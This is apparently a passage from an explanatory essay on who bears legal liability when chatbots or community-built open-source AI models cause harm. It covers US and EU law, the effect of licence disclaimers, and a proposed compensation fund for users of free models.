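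US law has not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed, treating the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed that reasoning. People have also brought product liability claims over ordinary commercial software. Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy consumers will drive the next wave of AI lawsuits* describes one such case, Lowe v. Cerner, over a system hospitals used to enter medical orders.

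These cases concern companies that sold or ran software as a business. American strict liability traditionally applies to people in the business of selling or distributing a product, so it is a poor fit for volunteers who give away a model. As in Europe, a claimant could still sue them for negligence.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also make a business that substantially modified a system liable as a developer. The bill has not become law, and it will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes first.

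### What disclaimers and licences can do

*Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)* notes that open-source licences usually deny liability and offer no warranty. These terms can defeat a claim that the volunteers promised working software. They can also help show that a user knew the risks, which matters when a British court decides whether she shares the blame. Businesses can settle by contract who is responsible for what. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes an American case, Sampson v. HeartWise, in which a software licence made clear that the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans, which helped the software company's defence.

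A licence can also limit how other people use the original maker's name. Comma.ai bars forks that change the safety code from using its openpilot trademark. In the EU this could protect the company as well as drivers, because a business that puts its name on a product, or lets someone else do so, can count as the product's manufacturer.

But a commercial supplier in the EU can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to a person injured by a defective product. Even if Elena clicked "I agree" on a page disclaiming responsibility for medical harm, she could still sue under the directive. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so the company couldn't protect itself by listing every bad reply Juniper might give. British law similarly stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. A licence also can't bind someone who never accepted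 it, such as a pedestrian hit by a car running modified driving software.

Volunteers can lose an open-source exemption under the AI Act because of their licence terms. The organisers of one GPT-4o petition proposed a non-commercial research licence, but the Commission doesn't consider such a licence open-source for the purposes of the Act. Volunteers who want to restrict dangerous uses can include proportionate safety terms without losing open-source status, though they would still need a way to find out that a user had broken those terms.

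### Who should bear the loss

Suppose that each year one Juniper user in 20,000 suffers an injury that costs €200,000, an average of €10 per user. The app company can add that to its subscription price and buy insurance. Under strict liability, volunteers who serve 5,000 users for free would owe an average of €50,000 a year, with no income to pay it. The sensible ones would probably stop, while anonymous developers who ignored the law would carry on. Former users would lose the people most likely to test the model and answer complaints.

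Exempting volunteers from liability also encourages commercial companies to check their work. Because the app company is liable for defects in the free model, it has a good reason to run the medication tests the volunteers missed, and perhaps to pay the charity to run them for everyone. That incentive disappears when people use the free version directly. The exemption makes it easier to keep Juniper available, but it can leave users who can't afford the subscription with nobody to sue.

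The exemption is hardest to justify to someone who never chose the risk, such as a child whose parent installed an altered companion. Making volunteers strictly liable wouldn't necessarily help that child, because a court can't collect €200,000 in damages from a volunteer who doesn't have it. A compensation fund could pay the child instead. If companies that build community models into paid products contributed €2 a year for each of 100,000 subscribers, the fund could cover one such injury a year among people using the free versions. A government that set up the fund could require careful testing and incident reports from any project whose users the fund covered.
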